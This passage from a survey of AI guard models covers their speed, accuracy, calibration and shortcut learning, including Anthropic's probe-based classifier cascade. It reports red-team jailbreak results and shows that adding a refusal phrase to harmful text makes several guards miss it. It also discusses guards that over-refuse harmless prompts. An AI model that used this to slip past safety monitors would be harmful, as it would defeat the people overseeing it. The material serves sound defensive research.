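ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as the larger Qwen3Guard model, yet it answered short inputs five times faster because it generates only one token. Its speed advantage shrinks on long inputs, where processing the input takes up more of the time. It also checks only one policy per run, so an operator with several policies would lose some of the advantage.

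GLiGuard is an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and can relate each word to the words before and after it. Its input includes the names of the possible labels, and instead of generating text, it rates each label with a small scoring layer. One run can therefore cover safety, 14 harm categories and 11 kinds of jailbreak.

GLiGuard is small but, on average, nearly as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It scored an F1 of 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on responses, against Qwen3Guard's 88.7 and 84.1. But it did much worse on answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, scoring 74.3 to Qwen3Guard's 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues list its sensitivity to harmless trigger words as an unsolved problem.

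The speeds come from GLiGuard's own developers, and one result looks odd. The smaller Qwen3Guard handled about 2.3 inputs per second at every batch size, while the larger one sped up from 2.5 to 19 as batches grew. The smaller model may not have been processing its batches in parallel, so the speeds are a rough guide at best.

### Guards that write out their reasons

Some guards write an explanation before the verdict, which helps them work through difficult cases and lets a reviewer check the reasoning. The guard in *GuardReasoner* (2025) writes about 260 tokens per message, compared with 17 for a version trained without reasoning. ARBITER, the guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes an argument that the message is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares free reasoning with reasoning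 limited to one sentence.

| Guard | Hardware | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardReasoner* | One H100 | 14 ms | 36 ms | 2.6 times |
| *Safety Through Reasoning*, free | Eight A100s | 19 ms | 51 ms | 2.7 times |
| *Safety Through Reasoning*, one sentence | Eight A100s | 19 ms | 26 ms | 1.3 times |
| ARBITER | One H100 | 67 ms | 664 ms | 9.9 times |

The last column is more informative than the times, which depend on the hardware and on how many messages the server processes together. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) similarly notes that, for its own type of guard, a proper comparison needs identical hardware, batch sizes and settings.

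*Safety Through Reasoning* recommends two-mode guards that normally answer immediately and reason only when a case or a custom policy calls for it, so operators don't have to pay for reasoning on every message.

*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order. It gives the verdict first, then the category, then a written critique, so an operator can stop it after the verdict to save time. The critiques still help during training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the same dataset with and without critiques written by larger models. Average F1 across four tests was 74.8 with critiques and 72.3 without. But on the test drawn from the same source as the training data, the version without critiques scored slightly higher, at 83.7 to 82.3. Learning to explain verdicts may mainly help a guard with unfamiliar material.

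A guard model can also reason without writing out its reasoning. CoLaGuard, from *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), runs a fixed number of intermediate steps on its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The computation this takes depends on the number of steps rather than the length of an explanation, but reviewers have no explanation to read.

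### Checking an answer while the main model writes it

Checking a response repeatedly as it grows wastes computation with an ordinary guard, which may have to reread all the text so far at each check. For a 320-token response checked every 32 tokens, it would read 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has a small scoring layer, called a classification head, on top of the language model. The head classifies the text after each new token. The model reuses what it has already computed for earlier tokens, so it reads each token only once.

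Training such a guard requires knowing where in a response the harm begins, but ordinary labels cover the whole response. Qwen's team estimated the starting point automatically. They cut off each unsafe response after every token and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe, another model judged the cut-off text by itself, because a harmless opening can easily lead to harmful continuations. The team marked the first token where this model also found the text unsafe as the start of the unsafe part. Lenin and colleagues avoided the estimate in their second training set by generating the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began.

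A single high score can be a false alarm, so streaming guards need a rule for when to stop a response. Qwen3Guard requires two unsafe tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. With scores of 0.10, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81, it would continue past the isolated 0.75 and stop at the fifth token.

Qwen3Guard's streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete responses. To test its timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and in nearly 86% of them the guard raised its first flag in that sentence. It was slower when the response included the main model's reasoning, catching about 67% of cases within the first 128 tokens.

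Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 ms per token when it checks 64 responses at once on an H100. That figure is the time for one step divided by the 64 responses. The full step takes 23.7 ms, so each response gets about 42 tokens checked per second. If the main model writes faster than that, the product must either slow the text down or show some of it unchecked.

### Advice instead of a block

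Huang and colleagues propose GuardAdvisor, a guard that advises the main model instead of blocking requests. It reads the prompt and writes a label with a short explanation. If it finds a problem, the product adds the explanation to the prompt before the main model answers. The main model could then respond to a request for romantic fiction with a non-explicit story instead of a refusal.

GuardAdvisor can also give advice on harmless prompts. For example, its advice for a request for live weather from a particular website is that the main model may not have access to it and shouldn't invent a forecast. A judge compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without advice, and preferred the answer with advice in 69% of cases that tested honesty and 63% of those that tested robustness to things like typing errors.

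GuardAdvisor's running time is less than 5% of the main model's. Flagged prompts add a longer delay because the main model has to process them again with the advice. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, the average time rose from 842 to 864 ms when 0.1% of prompts were harmful, and from 802 to 869 ms when 10% were. Across the two main models tested, the increase ranged from about 2% to 10%. These estimates vary only the share of harmful prompts, but warnings about honesty and typing errors also change the prompt, so delays could be longer in a product where those warnings are common.

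Like self-assessment, this design gives up some independence, because the main model still decides what to answer. It seems better suited to requests where the main concern is an overcautious refusal than to those where one harmful answer could be catastrophic.

### A production system: Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic combined several of these designs to protect its Claude models against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the first Constitutional Classifiers, the system learns from synthetic examples based on a written policy. The researchers changed it in three steps.

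The first change was to replace the separate prompt and response classifiers with an exchange classifier. The older system judged responses without their context, so it could miss attacks. The exchange classifier checks the prompt, then reads the prompt and response together while the main model is writing the response. This made attacks harder but increased the computation required by 50%, because a larger model now had to read the responses.

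To reduce the cost, the researchers built a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Since the small classifier's mistakes lead to a second check and not a refusal, it can be very sensitive. In this version it had about a third of the larger one's cost and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

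$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The small first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so making it more efficient saves the most. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer model and more efficient software account for a factor of 3, and the cascade itself for a little under a factor of 2.

The last step replaced the small classifier with a probe, which takes the main model's activations as input instead of its text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results, and converts the sum *z* into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same function that turned *u* − *s* into a score. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter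 classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe also has to score unfinished responses, although its training labels cover whole exchanges. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the opening toward 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could keep the score low until the harmful part. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't cause a response to be flagged.

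The probe did almost as well as the larger classifier on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. Their scores were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, so combining the probe and the larger classifier caught more than either did alone. This supports using layers that work in different ways, though the researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the same data they used to test it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

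In the production version, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the exchange would not be flagged, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

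The table compares the four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight dangerous questions answered, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
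| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, and 3.5% as much as the older safeguard. If the older safeguard added about 24% to the main model's computing, as the first Constitutional Classifiers did, the production version would add less than 1%.

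Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a trial that recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of every million requests. Some of those refusals would be correct, so 0.05% isn't the false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but the older system in their comparison refused only 0.073% of requests. The two intermediate versions refused less than the production version does.

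Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got all eight questions answered at half the detail of an unprotected model. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is harder than the older one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests of the two systems also used different main models and offered different rewards. Expert testers outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

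The probe works only with the main model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer that changes its main model needs a new probe, whereas a guard that reads text can stay in place. A company that uses someone else's closed model usually can't read that model's activations, but it can still build a cascade from two ordinary guards.

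## How accurate are guard models, and what do the scores leave out?

On public tests, the better open guards reach F1 scores of roughly 80 to 90 out of 100. Those tests contain a much larger share of harmful content than real traffic does, and some guards do much worse on previously unpublished prompts. A guard can therefore rank near the top of a comparison even if most of what it flags in real traffic is harmless.

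### Public comparisons

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis tested a range of guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general language models on the same 7,232 prompts. WildGuardTest, WildGuard's own test set, supplied 1,699 of them. Another 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a public chatbot. The last 450 came from XSTest, a handwritten set that includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words. Four of the guards came from NVIDIA, which partnered on the comparison, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

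The paper found no single best guard. Some caught more harmful prompts but blocked more harmless ones, and others did the reverse. Its headline figure averages the F1 scores from the three sets with equal weight, so the 450 handwritten prompts count as much as the 5,083 real ones. It tested only prompts, with the response field left empty, so the results don't measure how well a guard checks answers.

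Other researchers have published scores on the same three sets. The WildGuardTest scores in the table come from *HaloGuard 1.0*, and the rest come from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). The last column uses PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. NemoGuard is an NVIDIA guard from 2024.

| Guard | WildGuardTest (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | XSTest (F1) | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
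|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 70.6 | 94.6 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 88.9 | 68.9 | 90.8 | 20% |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 81.6 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 20% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 83.4 | 7% |

All four guards score lowest on ToxicChat, the set closest to real use. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest F1 in every column but raises by far the fewest false alarms on PHTest, so an operator mostly worried about blocking innocent users might still prefer it.

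A low F1 can also mean that a guard has the wrong threshold for a test set. Lek and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all possible thresholds to measure how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard scores 89.8 on this measure and NemoGuard 82.0, although NemoGuard has the higher F1. The smallest ShieldGemma is a more extreme case. On a set of responses called SafeRLHF, it scores 90.9 on the second measure, but its F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 is only 26.2. An operator that can adjust the threshold might therefore get good results from a guard with a low F1.

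Lek and colleagues built one of the guards they tested, LLaDA-Guard, and it came first with an average F1 of 84.91. WildGuard scored 84.83, and that difference is too small to rank one above the other.

Results for prompts don't carry over to responses. *TRACE* tested 18 guards on prompts, on final responses, and on the reasoning that some main models write before they respond. This reasoning can contain harmful detail even when the response is a refusal. Fourteen of the guards did best on prompts, less well on responses and worst on reasoning. These are four of the F1 scores:

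| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 50.7 |

The first three guards score within about two points of one another on prompts, but WildGuard scores 16 points lower than YuFeng-XGuard on responses. An operator who chose between them using only prompt scores would miss this gap.

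*TRACE* also asked the guards to point to the words that justified their verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard did this best, but its overlap with the correct passages was below 15 out of 100 on all three kinds of text. Even when a guard gives the right verdict, it may be little help to a reviewer who wants to know which sentence caused it.

Studies can report very different scores for the same guard on the same test set. *HaloGuard 1.0* and Lek and colleagues agree to within about a point on ToxicChat for most guards, but for the largest ShieldGemma, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an F1 of 72.9 and Lek and colleagues report 30.2. A likely cause is the wording of ShieldGemma's guideline, which each tester has to supply. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried seven instruction formats on each of five guards. The accuracy of the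 smallest ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point. A published score for a guard like ShieldGemma therefore reflects the tester's instructions as well as the guard itself.

### Prompts that no benchmark contains

The main part of Young's study tested whether guards do as well on new prompts as on published ones. It ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts, about 1,300 from public datasets and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2, with 5 billion parameters, was just 6.5 points less accurate on the new prompts. Young concludes that operators should give generalization more weight than overall accuracy when choosing a guard.

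The two groups of prompts aren't directly comparable, though, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that flags very little gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is lower on the new prompts even if it is equally good at spotting harm in both groups. The last two columns show a rough correction based on Young's totals. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard got right.

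| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
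| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| *A guard that flags everything* | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The drop is real and very large for the three best guards. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts differed between the two groups, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each. By Young's measure, a guard that flags every prompt would generalize best, because its accuracy would rise by 31 points.

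Granite Guardian 3.2's small drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that it generalizes well, because it was right on only about half of the public prompts and its accuracy had little room to fall. According to Young, it passed 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe and got 49.9% right, which leaves about 38% where it seems to have given no readable verdict rather than a wrong one. Sometimes it answered the user's request instead of classifying it, as NVIDIA's guard also did. The effect of such an output depends on the product's code, which might block a message that has no verdict or let it through.

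One possible explanation for the drop among the best guards is contamination, meaning that their makers trained them on the public prompts or close copies. Young suspects this but says the study can't prove it. Outsiders usually can't check because many guards' training sets are private.

The new prompts were also harder. Harmful intent is explicit in most of the public prompts but much less so in Young's, some of which an honest professional could have sent. A guard that had never seen either group would probably do worse on the new one. Young's annotators mostly agreed that such prompts deserve a refusal, but a guard's own policy may allow them.

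A third explanation is that the public prompts fit some guards' categories better than others'. Roughly 700 of the 800 harmful prompts are jailbreak attempts that other researchers had collected. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreaks and Llama Guard doesn't, which may explain much of the gap between their scores on these prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A small detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts that were new to it, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. This may be partly because the detector looks for manipulative wording, while many of the 200 prompts are plain requests. The prompts come from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the public benchmarks, so they may be familiar to other guards.

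Young's study shows that a high public score doesn't guarantee a high score on a different kind of prompt, but it isn't a basis for predicting how large the drop will be in a particular product. One person wrote all 145 prompts, in English, and chose styles that seemed likely to succeed. Young tested each guard on each prompt once, with no earlier conversation. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, which is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop but too large to rank guards that scored 42%, 47% and 50%.

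### When harmful messages are rare

Suppose a guard model has 90% recall and flags 1% of harmless messages. If it screens a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, it catches 900 harmful messages but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

If the guard kept the same recall but flagged only 0.05% of harmless messages, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and about 64% of the flags would be correct. For comparison, Anthropic's production classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic, counting both correct and mistaken refusals.

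In general, if *h* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + (1-h)\,f}$$

When *h* is very small, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does. In the first example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add 100 correct flags, but the 9,990 wrong ones would remain.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because harmful items make up so much of them. In the next table, the same guard (90% recall, 1% false alarms) is applied to three mixtures of messages. The last column shows what its precision would be if its false-alarm rate were 0.05%.

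| Mixture | Share harmful | Precision | F1 | Precision at 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The million messages above | 0.1% | 8% | 0.15 | 64% |
| ToxicChat | about 7% | 87% | 0.89 | 99% |
| Prompts in *TRACE* | 57% | 99% | 0.94 | over 99.9% |

The guard is the same in every row, but its F1 ranges from 0.15 to 0.94. On a test set like the one in the last row, cutting false alarms by a factor of 20 barely changes F1, so a guard's maker has little reason to try. In the first row, the same cut changes the review queue from mostly false alarms to mostly correct flags.

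A recall of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard and tested it on standard safety sets. When the guard reasoned before its verdict, it caught 76.9% of harmful items at the usual threshold and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the guard flagged no more than 1% of harmless items, recall fell to 13.8%. Without reasoning, recall at the same limit was 40.0%, although reasoning gave better overall accuracy.

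This happened because reasoning pushed the guard's scores toward 0 or 1. Its wrong verdicts had scores as extreme as its correct ones, so no threshold could separate the two. In one example, the guard's estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. The content of the reasoning may also have little effect on the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that when a guard that reads both text and images generated its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed.

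With a recall of 40%, the guard in the million-message example would catch 400 harmful messages and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 4%. Guards may do better in real products, because many of the harmless items in safety benchmarks are deliberately hard to classify, unlike most ordinary messages.

The public test sets are too small to show that a guard's false-alarm rate is very low. If a guard flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true false-alarm rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, by the usual rule for 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of items). Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm, and ToxicChat has fewer than 5,000.

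A guard's false-alarm rate can also rise after testing. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens to probes, the small classifiers that read a main model's activations, when the developer updates the main model but keeps the old probe and threshold. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the million-message example would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. An operator that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem. AUC changed by less than 0.006 in all the main comparisons because the probe still ranked messages about as well as before, even though their scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

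### Can an operator trust the guard's confidence?

Some operators want a guard to decide the clear cases and send the rest to a person. This works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts a calibrated guard gives with 80% confidence are correct.

*UniGuard* compares two versions of a small guard that decided a case only when their confidence passed a threshold. The version without calibration training had a high F1 on the cases it decided because those cases were easy. It decided far fewer cases than the other version and would have sent most of the work to reviewers.

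The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, for example 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of verdicts, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins. The first bin has 80 verdicts, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 85%, and the second has 20, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 12 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6%.

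*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely nine guards' confidence matches their accuracy on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Most of the guards were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

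The averages hide large differences between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. WildGuard was accurate on a set of jailbreak prompts, with an F1 of 92.8, but poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the main model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from a Qwen model and 37.3% on responses from the Koala model, so an operator that changes its main model may have to check its guard again.

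Liu and colleagues tried to repair the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides the guard's raw scores by a number *T* before turning them into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-s)/T}}$$

If *u* − *s* is 4, the ordinary probability is 0.98, and with *T* = 2 it falls to 0.88. A *T* above 1 moves the probability closer to 0.5 but never changes which verdict is more likely, so it can't correct a miss at a threshold of 0.5. Contextual calibration runs the guard on a blank message, measures which verdict it is biased toward, and adjusts later scores to compensate.

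Neither temperature scaling nor contextual calibration helped much. Temperature scaling lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. Contextual calibration reduced the first Llama Guard's error from 28.5% to 25.8% but increased WildGuard's to 24.1%.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method that reduced calibration error in Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. After the best version of this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had a calibration error of about 23% on the BeaverTails set of responses.

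LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and compares how well it can fill them in when the text is labelled safe and when it is labelled unsafe. Every word contributes to the score, whereas an ordinary guard, which predicts a label directly from the text, may react to a single phrase. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.8% across seven datasets, against 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. The method takes more computing power because by default it tests three sets of hidden words under each label.

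The lead over Llama Guard 3 is small, and ECE figures differ between studies. For WildGuard on ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8%, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0%. The two teams may have computed the scores or the bins differently, so comparisons within one study are safer.

Calibration also doesn't measure usefulness. A guard that gave each of the million messages a 0.1% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated but would catch nothing.

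Even a well-calibrated score can overstate the chance of harm when harmful messages are rarer than in the test. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful. In that set, harmful messages get a score of 0.9 nine times as often as harmless ones. In traffic with one harmful message for every 999 harmless ones, only about 0.9% of messages with that score would be harmful. An operator who read the score as a 90% chance of harm would overestimate it by a factor of about 100. This assumes that the harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble those in the test, which they often won't.

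### When people disagree about the right verdict

Every score so far was calculated as if the benchmark's labels were correct. The people who labelled WildGuard's and NVIDIA's data agreed only moderately, so other annotators would have labelled some of it differently. If 5% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, a guard that classifies every example correctly scores an F1 of 0.95. A guard may therefore lead a ranking by a point or two because it matches more of the annotators' mistakes.

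*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the guard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which it disagreed with a benchmark. They blamed the benchmark for 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard for 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided. They sided with the guard in 77% of the cases where it had called a prompt safe and the benchmark had called it harmful. For example, the benchmark had marked requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination as harmful. They sided with the guard in only 3% of the cases where it had called a prompt harmful and the benchmark had called it safe. With the corrected labels, the smaller HaloGuard's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%.

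Those examples are convincing, and the developers acknowledged that nearly all of the false alarms were the guard's mistakes. But they judged the cases by their own policy, which they also used to train the guard, so the result partly shows that the guard learned the policy. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they missed cases where the guard and the benchmark made the same mistake. Correcting those labels would make the guard's score worse, so the true miss rate under their policy is probably somewhat above 3.1%.

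Using AI models as annotators avoids some human inconsistency but introduces shared errors. *TRACE* takes most of its labels from a majority vote of three models, one of which is a Qwen model. If Qwen3Guard has inherited errors from that model, the benchmark may count some of them as correct.

Labels also go out of date. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test on the moderation dataset the company published in 2022. OpenAI gave the guard its current internal policies but had to adapt one that had changed since people labelled the data. Guards that follow only their makers' newer rules get no such adjustment in a public comparison.

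### Errors that fall on some users more than others

A guard's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. The clearest measurements compare languages. The smaller HaloGuard model flags 4.3% of harmless English prompts. In its developers' multilingual test, it flags 16.2% of harmless prompts in a group of mostly European languages, 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian and Nepali languages. The larger model still flags 60.7% in the last group. The English figure comes from different test sets, so the comparison isn't exact, but a guard that flags two thirds of harmless messages in Hindi or Tamil is of little use to people who write in those languages.

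The smaller HaloGuard misses fewer harmful prompts in every other language group than in English, partly because it flags so many prompts that it also catches most of the harmful ones. A vendor that reported only recall could therefore present this guard as better in Hindi than in English.

F1 doesn't show the difference either. The smaller HaloGuard's F1 averages 86.1 across the languages in the test, close to the scores of guards several times its size.

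A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these comparisons reports errors separately by English dialect, or by the writer's age, ethnicity or religion. To measure this, a benchmark would have to record who wrote each message or include the same message in different dialects. Without that, a serious problem could go unnoticed. If 1% of an app's messages are in a dialect that the guard wrongly flags 10% of the time, and it wrongly flags 0.9% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate is still only about 1%.

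## Why do guard models make systematic mistakes?

Guard models often repeat the same kind of mistake because they learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine whether content is harmful. For example, if most training prompts that mention guns are harmful, a guard can score well by flagging the word "gun". It will then flag a museum's question about how to display an antique gun.

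Training rewards correct verdicts regardless of how the guard reaches them. It therefore does little to teach the guard anything harder than a shortcut unless the training data includes enough examples where the shortcut fails.

### An empty cell in the training data

The most thoroughly studied shortcut in guards concerns refusals. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. They counted its responses to harmful prompts by whether each was a refusal and whether it was harmful:

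| | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
| Not a refusal | 2,294 | 8,341 |

None of the 10,651 refusals in the dataset is harmful, so training never penalizes a guard for treating refusal wording as proof of safety. Labeling every refusal safe and every other response unsafe would correctly classify 89% of the responses in the table, without using any information about what they explain or describe.

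The cell is empty largely because of how developers collect examples. They tend to get safe responses from aligned models, which refuse, and harmful ones from models that comply. But real chatbots can refuse and comply in the same response, as in the earlier chemical-agent example.

The audit counts responses by their labels. WildGuard's labelling rules treat a response that declines and then complies as compliance, so a few of the 8,341 harmful responses may contain refusal wording. In GR-Train, the dataset behind GuardReasoner, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts are labelled harmful, or about 1 in 173.

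### Testing whether guards use the shortcut

When a feature predicts the labels in a dataset, a guard could learn that feature as a shortcut, but it may have learned a better rule. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) separates three questions: whether a feature predicts the labels, whether the guard's verdicts vary with the feature, and whether changing only the feature changes the verdict.

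A guard model's decisions can depend a lot on how its input is marked. Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied guards that check the actions of AI agents, using data in which a marker surrounds some text from outside sources. As a guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked harmless actions 74 percentage points more often when the marker was present. Rewording only the marker lowered its blocking of harmless actions by about 17 points. The same edit didn't change how often another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, blocked actions.

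Feng and colleagues tested the third question for refusals on nine guards from six families. They took responses that people had labelled harmful and added a short refusal phrase to each. The harmful content was unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". They tried three refusal phrases on each response and, as a control, three sentences that express no refusal.

Their main measure is the detection failure rate:

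$$\text{DFR} = \frac{\text{harmful responses flagged at first but passed after at least one of the three phrases}}{\text{all harmful responses in the test}}$$

WildGuardTest has 282 harmful responses, and WildGuard flagged 190 of them in their original form. When a refusal phrase was added, it missed about 106 of those 190, or 37.72% of all 282. Its recall therefore fell from 67% to about 30%.

| Guard | Training data | Harmful responses caught before the change | DFR with refusal phrases | DFR with control text |
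|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
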